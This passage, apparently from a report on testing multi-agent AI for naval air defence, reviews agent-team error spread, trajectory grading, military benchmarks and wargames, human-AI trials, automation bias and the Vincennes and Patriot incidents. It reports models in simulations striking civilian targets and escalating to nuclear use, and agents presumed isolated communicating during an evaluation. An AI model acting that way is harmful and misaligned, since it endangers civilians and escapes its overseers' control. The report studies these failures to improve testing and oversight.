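The error factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the text of the traces, of how much extra work errors caused. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, which is 1.18 times as many failures. The error factor also did not predict success once the researchers had allowed for other differences between the designs. The traces do support the more modest claim that teams make fewer mistakes of some kinds when somebody checks the members' work. Centralised teams left out an earlier fact in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams.

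The number of turns matters to a watch officer because the agents in the invented task group have 20 seconds to prepare a recommendation. If each turn took one second and the turns ran one after another, a single agent would need about 7 seconds and a centralised team about 28. Agents working in parallel would need less time, but they might still not finish within the limit.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success. It explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in configurations held out from the fitting. A simpler formula based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 per cent, so their measurements of coordination added very little. The full formula picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks, and its predicted success rates were much less reliable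 on a benchmark not used in the fitting.

An orchestrator that catches other agents' mistakes can also spread its own. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection. Let β be the rate at which an agent adopts an error from an agent it is connected to, δ the rate at which agents drop errors, and ρ a measure of how densely the team is connected. A new error spreads if

β × ρ > δ

ρ is 2 for an orchestrator with four agents and 4 for five agents that all message one another. If agents adopted errors equally readily in both teams, the fully connected team would have to correct errors twice as fast to stop them spreading. In the experiments, however, errors quickly saturated teams with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. This may be because agents question an orchestrator less than they question one another.

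This is compatible with the benefit of central checking, because the effect of an error depends on where it begins. If the identification agent mislabels a contact, the orchestrator may catch the error, but if the orchestrator itself misreads the label, it can pass the mistake to all the other agents. Testers can measure both effects by planting the same false label in each agent in turn and counting how many others repeat it.

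Discussion between agents can also remove correct information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated the probabilities of events. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases don't show how often such failures happen.

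### Grading the trajectory

A team of agents can reach the right answer through a faulty process. Suppose the identification agent reads the transponder record of the wrong contact, finds nothing, and correctly labels a missile "probable missile". A tester who grades only labels will count this as a success. But if the wrong record belongs to an airliner next time, the agent will label a real missile as civilian. The tester would have to grade the whole trajectory (the sequence of queries, messages and tool uses) to catch the fault before it does harm.

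Agents often reach correct answers despite making mistakes along the way. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' list of failures to the trajectories of agents carrying out investigations. An agent had approved something wrong in 66 to 94 per cent of failed trajectories, depending on the model. The same fault appeared in 14, 43 and 50 per cent of the successful ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, reports that faulty runs often finish without any error message, so testers cannot rely on error messages to identify which trajectories to read.

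Richard and colleagues treat the trajectory as the basic unit of an agent's behaviour partly because each output becomes the next input, so a small random difference early on can change the rest of the run. Testers can therefore know how much a model's answers to a single question vary without knowing how much a team's final recommendation will vary.

Grading trajectories requires a complete record of which agents communicated with each other. Testers cannot assume they have one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents presumed to be isolated had communicated during an evaluation in July.

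People can read a few hundred trajectories, but a large campaign produces many thousands, so researchers use language models as graders. The grader used by Cemri and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77 with human experts, compared with 0.88 for the experts with one another. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the labels, these scores mean agreement on 88.5 and 94 per cent of labels. This is good enough to compare common kinds of failure, but when a failure is rare, most of the flagged cases can be false alarms. Suppose a serious fault occurs in 20 of 1,000 trajectories, and the grader catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 65 trajectories, 49 of them wrongly.

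Graders are also less reliable at identifying the cause of a failure than at judging the outcome. In *MAESTRO*, several models were given the same final responses and the correct answers, but disagreed about exactly what had gone wrong. In MASEval, Gemini 3.0 Flash marked the answers in every condition, including its own answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model judges share mistakes with the models they mark, which is a reason not to use the same model for both roles.

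An ordinary program can check many steps without a language model. In the retail benchmark that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy used, for example, a program checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state. The task group's testers could do the same for launcher numbers, the age of each position and the contact whose record an agent opened. A model could then grade what remains, such as whether a summary dropped the word "possibly", while people mark a random sample to measure the model's grading errors.

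### Military judgement, one model at a time

Military benchmarks have mostly tested what a model recommends from a description of a battle. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models separately on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries, places and weapons, reduced large wars to single engagements, and had two experts in military law annotate each scenario. They scored each recommendation on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of the force. They also calculated a compliance score, the share of legal constraints that a model followed when it had an opportunity to break them.

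The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law. Small models, of the kind that might run on a vehicle or ship without a link to a data centre, broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios around legal dilemmas, such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings, so this figure does not predict how often such a model would break the law in routine operations. The results suggest that a model's size matters a great deal when legal advice is most needed.

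The researchers then removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information, added contradictory reports, and compressed models to four bits per parameter so that they would fit on smaller computers. Missing information and compression each caused severe drops in performance. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answered reduced legal violations. Since a ship may well have to use a compressed model, the navy should test that version rather than the original.

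The comparison between commercial and open models is less reliable. A model trained on accounts of a battle may reproduce what happened instead of reasoning about what to do. Li and colleagues gave models the opening of a scenario to continue and discarded any scenario that a model reproduced from memory. Their more sensitive check for memorised text works only on open models, because it needs internal data that commercial suppliers do not release. Some of the commercial models' advantage could therefore come from memorisation. The scenarios also have little in common with a missile raid at sea. More than 40 per cent take place in mountains or forests, and only 14 per cent concern wars between states.

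### Wargames between interacting agents

In wargames, agents respond to one another, usually as rival nations. In the best-known early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated nations choose diplomatic and military actions, with the same language model playing all eight in each run. All five models they tried escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so a navy cannot use the result to predict how a current model would behave.

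Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, also simulated interacting nations but examined which targets they attacked. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three models chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That conclusion is sound for the released versions of these models, but Drinkall does not claim that it predicts how versions adapted for military use would behave.

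The average casualty value of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall assigned a casualty value to each available action, so the average measures the models' willingness to choose harmful options from a fixed list. The increase has at least two possible causes. The models may become more tolerant of harm as a crisis goes on, or they may respond in much the same way to a situation that keeps getting worse. A tester could distinguish between these by giving the situation from a late turn to an agent with no memory of the crisis. If that agent chose milder actions, the history of the exchange would be contributing to the increase, and clearing an agent's memory between watches might reduce it.

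The agents in both wargames were rivals with separate goals. Agents that share a goal can fail in other ways, such as leaving out a doubt when they relay a message. WARBENCH does not cover these failures either, because it tests models individually. The closest evidence therefore comes from the experiments on office and coding teams for how agents work together, and from the military benchmarks for what they would recommend.

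### What carries over to defence

The percentages from these experiments do not apply to defence. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found 18 points of noise in one experiment on retail tasks and almost none on airline tasks, with the same model and software. Because the noise differed so much between retail and airline tasks, a navy has no reason to expect either figure to hold in a missile raid.

Some mechanisms probably do carry over, because they depend on how the teams work rather than on the subject of the tasks. A model that misreads an error message from a customer-service tool could misread one from a radar. Dividing a task into steps that depend on one another takes extra time and loses information, whether the goal is to craft a wall or launch an interceptor. On that basis, the task group's problem is the less promising kind, because each agent needs the previous agent's answer. Several contacts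 at once would be more like the finance tasks, since separate agents could investigate them in parallel. Dividing the work among five specialists, though it may seem natural to a designer, may therefore be worse than having one agent per contact handle the whole chain, followed by a single allocation step.

The largest difference from defence use is that in most of the office and coding tasks, nobody is trying to make the agents fail. An enemy who learned that the team grows confident after two agents agree would try to deceive two agents. In MASEval's security tests, which include an attacker, results varied by more than 30 points when only the framework changed, but the attacker stayed the same throughout and targeted a travel planner.

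A navy could test for itself whether five agents do better than one by replaying the same 249 raids to the five agents and to a single agent with all their tools. It would grade the agents' trajectories as well as their recommendations. At 100 seconds a raid, the two sets would take about 14 hours on one simulator, and they would probably reveal a 10-point difference if the agents were about as variable as those in the retail tests. The test would not show how the watch officer responds to the recommendations, and an officer might question a hesitant answer from one agent more readily than a confident recommendation from five.

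## Trials with military operators

A navy has to validate the officer and the agents working together, because the officer may refuse, alter or misunderstand the agents' advice. Only trials with people can show whether a confident recommendation from five agents makes an officer less careful.

### People, machine and both together

Testers need to score the officer with existing equipment, the agents alone, and the officer with the agents on the same raids. Suppose the officer alone makes a sound decision in 80 raids out of 100, and the agents alone in 90. Working with the agents, the officer corrects three of their ten bad recommendations but replaces eight good ones with bad ones, so together they make 85 sound decisions. A trial that compared only officers with and without the agents would show a gain of five, but not that the officer's changes did more harm than good.

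*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

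In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, asked industry for software that can test any supplier's AI against government criteria, under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), experts would use the software to assess workload, usability and mission performance with people alone, AI alone and both together, and it would also simulate failing networks. Peck, writing in Military Times, quotes the notice's central question, whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The notice requests a test system, so it contains no results.

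### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, programmers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Each experiment covered a single function, so they tested decision support but not several agents working together.

| Round | Task | Who took part | Main published result |
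|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Five development teams, US and Canadian battle managers | Decisions seven times faster with the tools |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon system for an identified target | Seven development teams, battle management crews | 30 times as many options as people alone |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a full course of action, with supporting aircraft and timing | Seven development teams, US, Canadian and British operators | 97 per cent of the best tool's options viable, against 48 per cent for people |

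The first round had the clearest design. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that refers to the error rate, twice as many answers would also contain twice as many mistakes.

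Because the unaided phase came first, the battle managers had more practice by the time they used the tools. They had also helped to refine those tools during the sprint. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could hide a loss of accuracy. Testers could control for practice by having half the crews start with the tools, and could bring in crews who had no part in the design.

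In DASH 2, two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as being as accurate as people, and reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The Air Force also collected data on workload and teamwork, but Henley gives no figures for either.

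Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious in public. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the machines produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. But he adds that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives an example of these subtle errors, a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A battle manager in a hurry could easily approve that option, since the weapon suits the target and only the weather rules it out.

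The reported gain in speed depends on the measure. Breaking Defense compares the time per option and gets a 400-fold advantage. Comparing the total times, eight seconds and 16 minutes, gives 120-fold. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, as saying "16-fold". Claude wants a person to confirm that every option is viable, and the eight seconds do not include that check. If checking took one minute per option, ten options would take just over ten minutes, and the advantage over the 16-minute human process would fall to about 1.6-fold.

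### What the 97 per cent means

DASH 3 produced the most quoted result. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and "the best in machine-class solutions" were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable.

The comparison sets the best of several machines against people in general. Picking the winner after scoring makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable options 80 per cent of the time, and judges score 30 options from each. By chance alone, the highest of the seven scores would average about 89 per cent. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer should still retest the winner on new scenarios before relying on its score. The Air Force has not published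 scores for the other tools or for the best human crew, either of which would make the comparison fairer.

Ohlund acknowledges in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the conditions also favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their real networks and data.

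People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the company with the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to do that work whenever the orders changed, and the reported minute may not include it. The result is good evidence that software can outperform people on an unfamiliar problem with well-prepared data, but much weaker evidence about experienced crews doing their usual job.

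The score also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error found in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool that still ignored cloud when choosing an infrared weapon might not have lost marks.

The Air Force ran the experiment, built one of the seven tools and evaluated the options. It has not named the judges, published their criteria or said whether they knew which options came from machines. A judge who knows the source may be harsher or more lenient, so testers normally hide it. The public accounts also omit the numbers of participants and scored options, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty of either percentage.

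The largest gap in the published figures is a score for people and machine working together. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the tools' outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. This suggests that people did improve on them, but the figures don't show by how much. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". That may prove true, but to improve on the machine's 97 per cent, operators would have to fix more bad options than they spoiled good ones, and only three in every 100 are bad.

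### Three tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force's Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH) linked the functions that three earlier rounds had tried with separate tools. One tool worked out what could be done about an object, another matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and a third built courses of action around the matches. An orchestrator developed by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. In each run the three tools came from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

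This is the closest that the Air Force's published experiments come to the invented task group, and it raises the problem of composition. If seven suppliers each offered a tool for each of the three functions, a buyer could assemble 343 different chains. The smooth exchange of data is good evidence that the tools can be connected, but Ohlund takes it as proof that the military can plug in whichever tool is best. A new weapon-matching tool could make the final course of action better or worse, depending on how the third tool uses its output, and testers can find out which only by scoring the whole chain.

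The operators also served as evaluators, and the developers sat behind them, changing the tools as the work went on. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the volume and quality of the courses of action rose markedly in the second week. By then the tools were better and the crews had a week's practice, and Henley doesn't separate the effects of the two. The only figure for speed comes from one captain, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and later completed five or six in the same time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, so there are no published error rates from MASH yet.

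### Trials of slower staff work

In staff planning, people have hours rather than seconds to check the agents' work. DIU's Thunderforge project is the best-known American attempt to use agents for such planning. DIU chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Thunderforge's agents are meant to criticise war plans from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces an IEEE Spectrum report.

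In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an item in Breaking Defense about Thunderforge and a new eBook from Scale AI. According to the summary, independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

No test report appears to be public beyond this promotional material. The summary does not identify the research organisation, the task or the people who graded the output. It also does not give the number of teams or state that they used Thunderforge rather than other agents. The figure is also ambiguous. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours if the time fell by 36 per cent, or about 7.4 hours if the rate of work rose by 36 per cent. Control groups are the right design, so the test may well have been a good one, but outsiders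 cannot judge it. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), published in July, calls such agents "already proven" in American pilot systems but leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

A small Army trial of the same kind of staff work is easier to assess because its organisers described what they did. Weist and Kepley's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College with two students who built four agents. One agent worked through the orders and doctrine, one analysed the enemy, one combined their answers and one wrote the briefing. The 14 students took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), while the pair took two hours (four person-hours), including an hour to set up the agents.

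Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. This score penalises good ideas that the humans missed, as would Braga and colleagues' proposed measure of agreement with experts' choices. The trial had only one run, and its two groups differed in size as well as tools.

The agents' omissions are more informative than the score. The agents left out some elements, such as risk assessments, because they were not instructed to include them. The briefing agent could not have noticed, since it saw only the other agents' answers and not the original orders. A commander would have received a fluent document with no sign that anything was missing. The trial shows on a small scale how an omission early in a chain of agents can carry through to the final document.

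Researchers in Brazil have begun a study with working military analysts, but it tests a single assistant rather than a team of agents. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline system that finds passages in technical manuals and answers questions about them. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts took a ten-question test with the manual beside them. Three answered every question correctly and one scored eight. The system also scored eight, equal to the lowest analyst's score, although the researchers describe this as matching the human score.

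The system finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, compared with an average of 26.5 minutes for the analysts. When it also wrote the justification an analyst would need to check each answer, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44 to 97 per cent.

The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. No analyst has yet used the assistant in the study, so the study provides a baseline for workload but no evidence that the assistant reduces it. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same four people repeat the task with the assistant. They should use a new image of similar difficulty, because the analysts may otherwise be faster just from remembering the first one.

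The UK's Intelligent Ship project more closely resembles the task group. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory connected agents from several suppliers and evaluated how they worked with one another and with a crew in a simulated warship. Such an evaluation can show whether a crew understands advice shaped by several agents, and what happens when those agents disagree. To show that the agents improve a crew's decisions, evaluators would also need results from comparable crews working without them.

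### Why people accept wrong advice

Claude's answer to unviable options was to keep a person in the loop, and the Pentagon relies on the same safeguard for Agent Network. The published DASH results do not show how often operators noticed an unviable option. According to the official account of DASH 3, operators' trust in the tools grew steadily. Growing trust is reasonable when a tool performs well, but it also gives people less reason to check the tool's output.

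In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. The watch officer could likewise miss a missile that the agents fail to report, or accept their label when they wrongly identify an airliner as hostile.

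The type of help the software gives also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to choose which unit should engage each target. The software either organised the information or recommended a choice. When it was usually reliable, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it organised the information. A display that shows an officer which escorts are in range may therefore be safer than one that recommends an escort, though slower to use. The sample was small, and a navy would need to repeat the comparison with its own crews.

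In the largest study, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) examined who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How often people switched also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

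The result suggests that a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. This isn't proof, because Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice but not participants' level of knowledge. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained officers may do better because they know the aircraft, or worse because they have only a few seconds and several other tasks.

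### How many agents one officer can supervise

Research on unmanned vehicles offers a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. If a machine can work alone for a time NT and then needs the operator's attention for a time IT, the number that the operator can manage is

N = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle can work independently for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator could manage four vehicles. The formula assumes that the operator switches instantly and notices at once when a vehicle needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time that vehicles spend waiting because the operator is busy, is working out what is going on or hasn't noticed a problem. If those delays add ten seconds to the 20, the operator could manage only three vehicles. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation,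 including the delays cut the estimate by up to 67 per cent. Even when operators only had to step in if something went wrong, the estimate fell by 36 per cent, because they still lost track of the situation.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. Each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight towards new targets while doing other tasks. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles. The researchers suggest that performance deteriorates once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

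The limit of 16 does not apply to the task group. The missiles worked independently, so an operator could neglect one without affecting the rest, whereas the officer's five agents form a chain. The officer also sees their combined answer, so a sixth agent might add no on-screen work but make the answer harder to check. The busy-time measure is more useful because it does not depend on the number of agents. If an officer needs 25 seconds to check a recommendation properly and one arrives every 30 seconds, checking alone takes up 83 per cent of the watch.

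Scale AI proposes moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which usually means that they supervise and can intervene but no longer approve every step. This would spare commanders routine approvals, but they would have to rely more on noticing what the agents have missed, which the students in the flight simulation did badly.

### Testing supervision with planted errors

A high approval rate can result from an inattentive officer as easily as from an excellent system. Even the reasons officers record for refusals cover only the errors they noticed.

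Testers can learn more by planting errors whose location they know. Airport security already works this way, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. For the task group, testers would replay simulated raids in which they know the right answer and alter some of the recommendations. Suppose two officers each receive 200 recommendations, 20 of them with planted errors:

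| Result | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Planted errors refused | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound recommendations refused | 2 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

Both officers approve 90 per cent, but the first catches nine errors in ten and the second catches one in ten, which is no better than refusing at random. Testers also need the last row, because an officer could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

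The planted errors should vary in how easy they are for the officer to find. A recommendation to fire an interceptor that the display lists as already launched tests whether the officer reads the screen. An identification based on another contact's transponder record tests whether the officer asks for the evidence. If the officer doesn't notice that two missiles have been merged into one track, the fault may lie in the display or the sensors rather than the officer's attention. Some raids should also include a missile that the agents never report, because an officer who rejects every bad recommendation could still miss it.

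Errors in the trial also need to be rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. An officer who has just seen 20 errors in 200 recommendations will be more alert than one who has seen none for a month.

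The test takes a long time because the errors are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that officers catch more than 90 per cent of a certain kind of error, testers must plant 29 such errors and the officers must catch them all. If one recommendation in 50 contains such an error, the test needs 1,450 recommendations, or about 40 hours at 100 seconds each. A navy could spread them over many officers during ordinary simulator training, although the result would then describe the group and not any one officer. Officers should know that the exercises contain planted errors but not when to expect them.

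Testers should present officers with the same errors with 13 seconds to decide, with 40 seconds, and with no time limit. If officers catch most errors without a limit but few in 13 seconds, more training in scepticism will not help much, and the navy needs fewer recommendations or earlier warning. Repeating the test with advice that appears to come from human staff would show whether officers check the agents less carefully than they check their colleagues.

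## Evidence from systems in operation

Operational records cover crews who believed a missile was coming, whereas an officer in a trial with planted errors knows that none is. The records also include failures that no tester thought to stage. In three of the best-documented cases, people were killed by mistake.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain decided to fire at the aircraft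 about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas with a civil transponder code | Unknown, assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | Still the civil code, climbing past 6,000 feet | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | An F-14 closing on the ship, though one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
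| 06:53 | Climbing past 11,000 feet at about 380 knots | Repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 when the first missile hits | 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator who reported it was using a separate receiver that picks up replies from a chosen range. He had set that range to cover the airfield, and it did not move with the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals farther than normal, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the runway. Investigators could not verify the source. The ship's main system, which matches each reply to a track, never recorded a military code for this aircraft. The operator probably made the same mistake as a fusion agent that attributes one object's report to another object's track. A colleague then put the label "F-14" on the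 main display, where it stayed although the code never reappeared.

The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. They came mainly from one petty officer, whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed them on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large shared displays could not show altitude in real time. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, accepted a medical team's suggested explanation of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person sure of what is happening misreads evidence that does not fit.

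Some later accounts blame a change of track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and within minutes the number changed to 4131. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states as fact that the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the US Navy jet that now had that number. *The Vincennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the mix-up as only one possible explanation.

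The official timeline partly supports the theory. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner. But the system dropped the track 40 seconds later, apparently before the reports of descent reached the captain. The released timeline also contains no such question from him, though censors removed many entries. The theory cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the tapes, because investigators could not recover what the captain and the two senior officers beside him had selected on their own consoles.

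Several people recognised that the aircraft might not be hostile. When an officer aboard the Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors identified it as an airliner and said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not recall hearing them. The frigate's captain also judged it to be no threat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes his view that the aircraft, track 4131, had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his judgement to himself because he assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave it a better picture. In a multi-agent system, agents that defer to a supposedly better-informed agent would likewise fail to provide an independent check.

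Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would probably have fired anyway. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The record cannot show what would have happened without the errors, but a navy could replay the seven minutes to many crews, leave out the false reports for half of them, and compare how many in each group fire.

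The crew had trained for parts of the problem. In May they had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic, and they had also trained against small boats. The inquiry describes no exercise that combined a gunfight with an airliner climbing out of a nearby military airfield. A hurried deployment had cut short one fleet exercise and ruled out two others, and one of the officers coordinating air defence had not finished qualifying for that post. Recent experience would also have led the crew to expect a military aircraft rather than an airliner. Of 150 challenges that American ships in the region had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

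The ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed throughout. It would have passed a test of its radar and tracking alone, because the failure arose in how people selected, labelled and repeated its measurements.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptors at missiles and aircraft. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It cautioned that they involved complex chains of failures and that the data were often insufficient to identify exact causes.

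In the two shoot-downs, the system mistook one friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other, a Tornado, for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado judged the criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad, because an aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. It also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment had not arrived.

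The American panel found similar weaknesses across the force. The electronic system that should have identified friendly aircraft "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft lacked the links to compare their tracks, and even a battery's connection to its own headquarters was sometimes weak. The panel also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating rules and the training that had taught operators to trust the software.

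That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people would react too slowly. But in the 30 days of fighting there were only nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on only one flight in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In an attack by 900 missiles, with the same number of friendly flights, fewer than one warning in 200 would be wrong. Operators who learned to trust the software in exercises with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would therefore have trusted its warnings too much in this war.

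Earlier testing had revealed at least one of these faults. The identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Testing can prevent harm from such a fault only if someone has the authority and money to correct it before the system is used in war. Testers had less chance of finding the missing links between units, because a shortage of flight simulators limited one major operational test to a single battery at a time.

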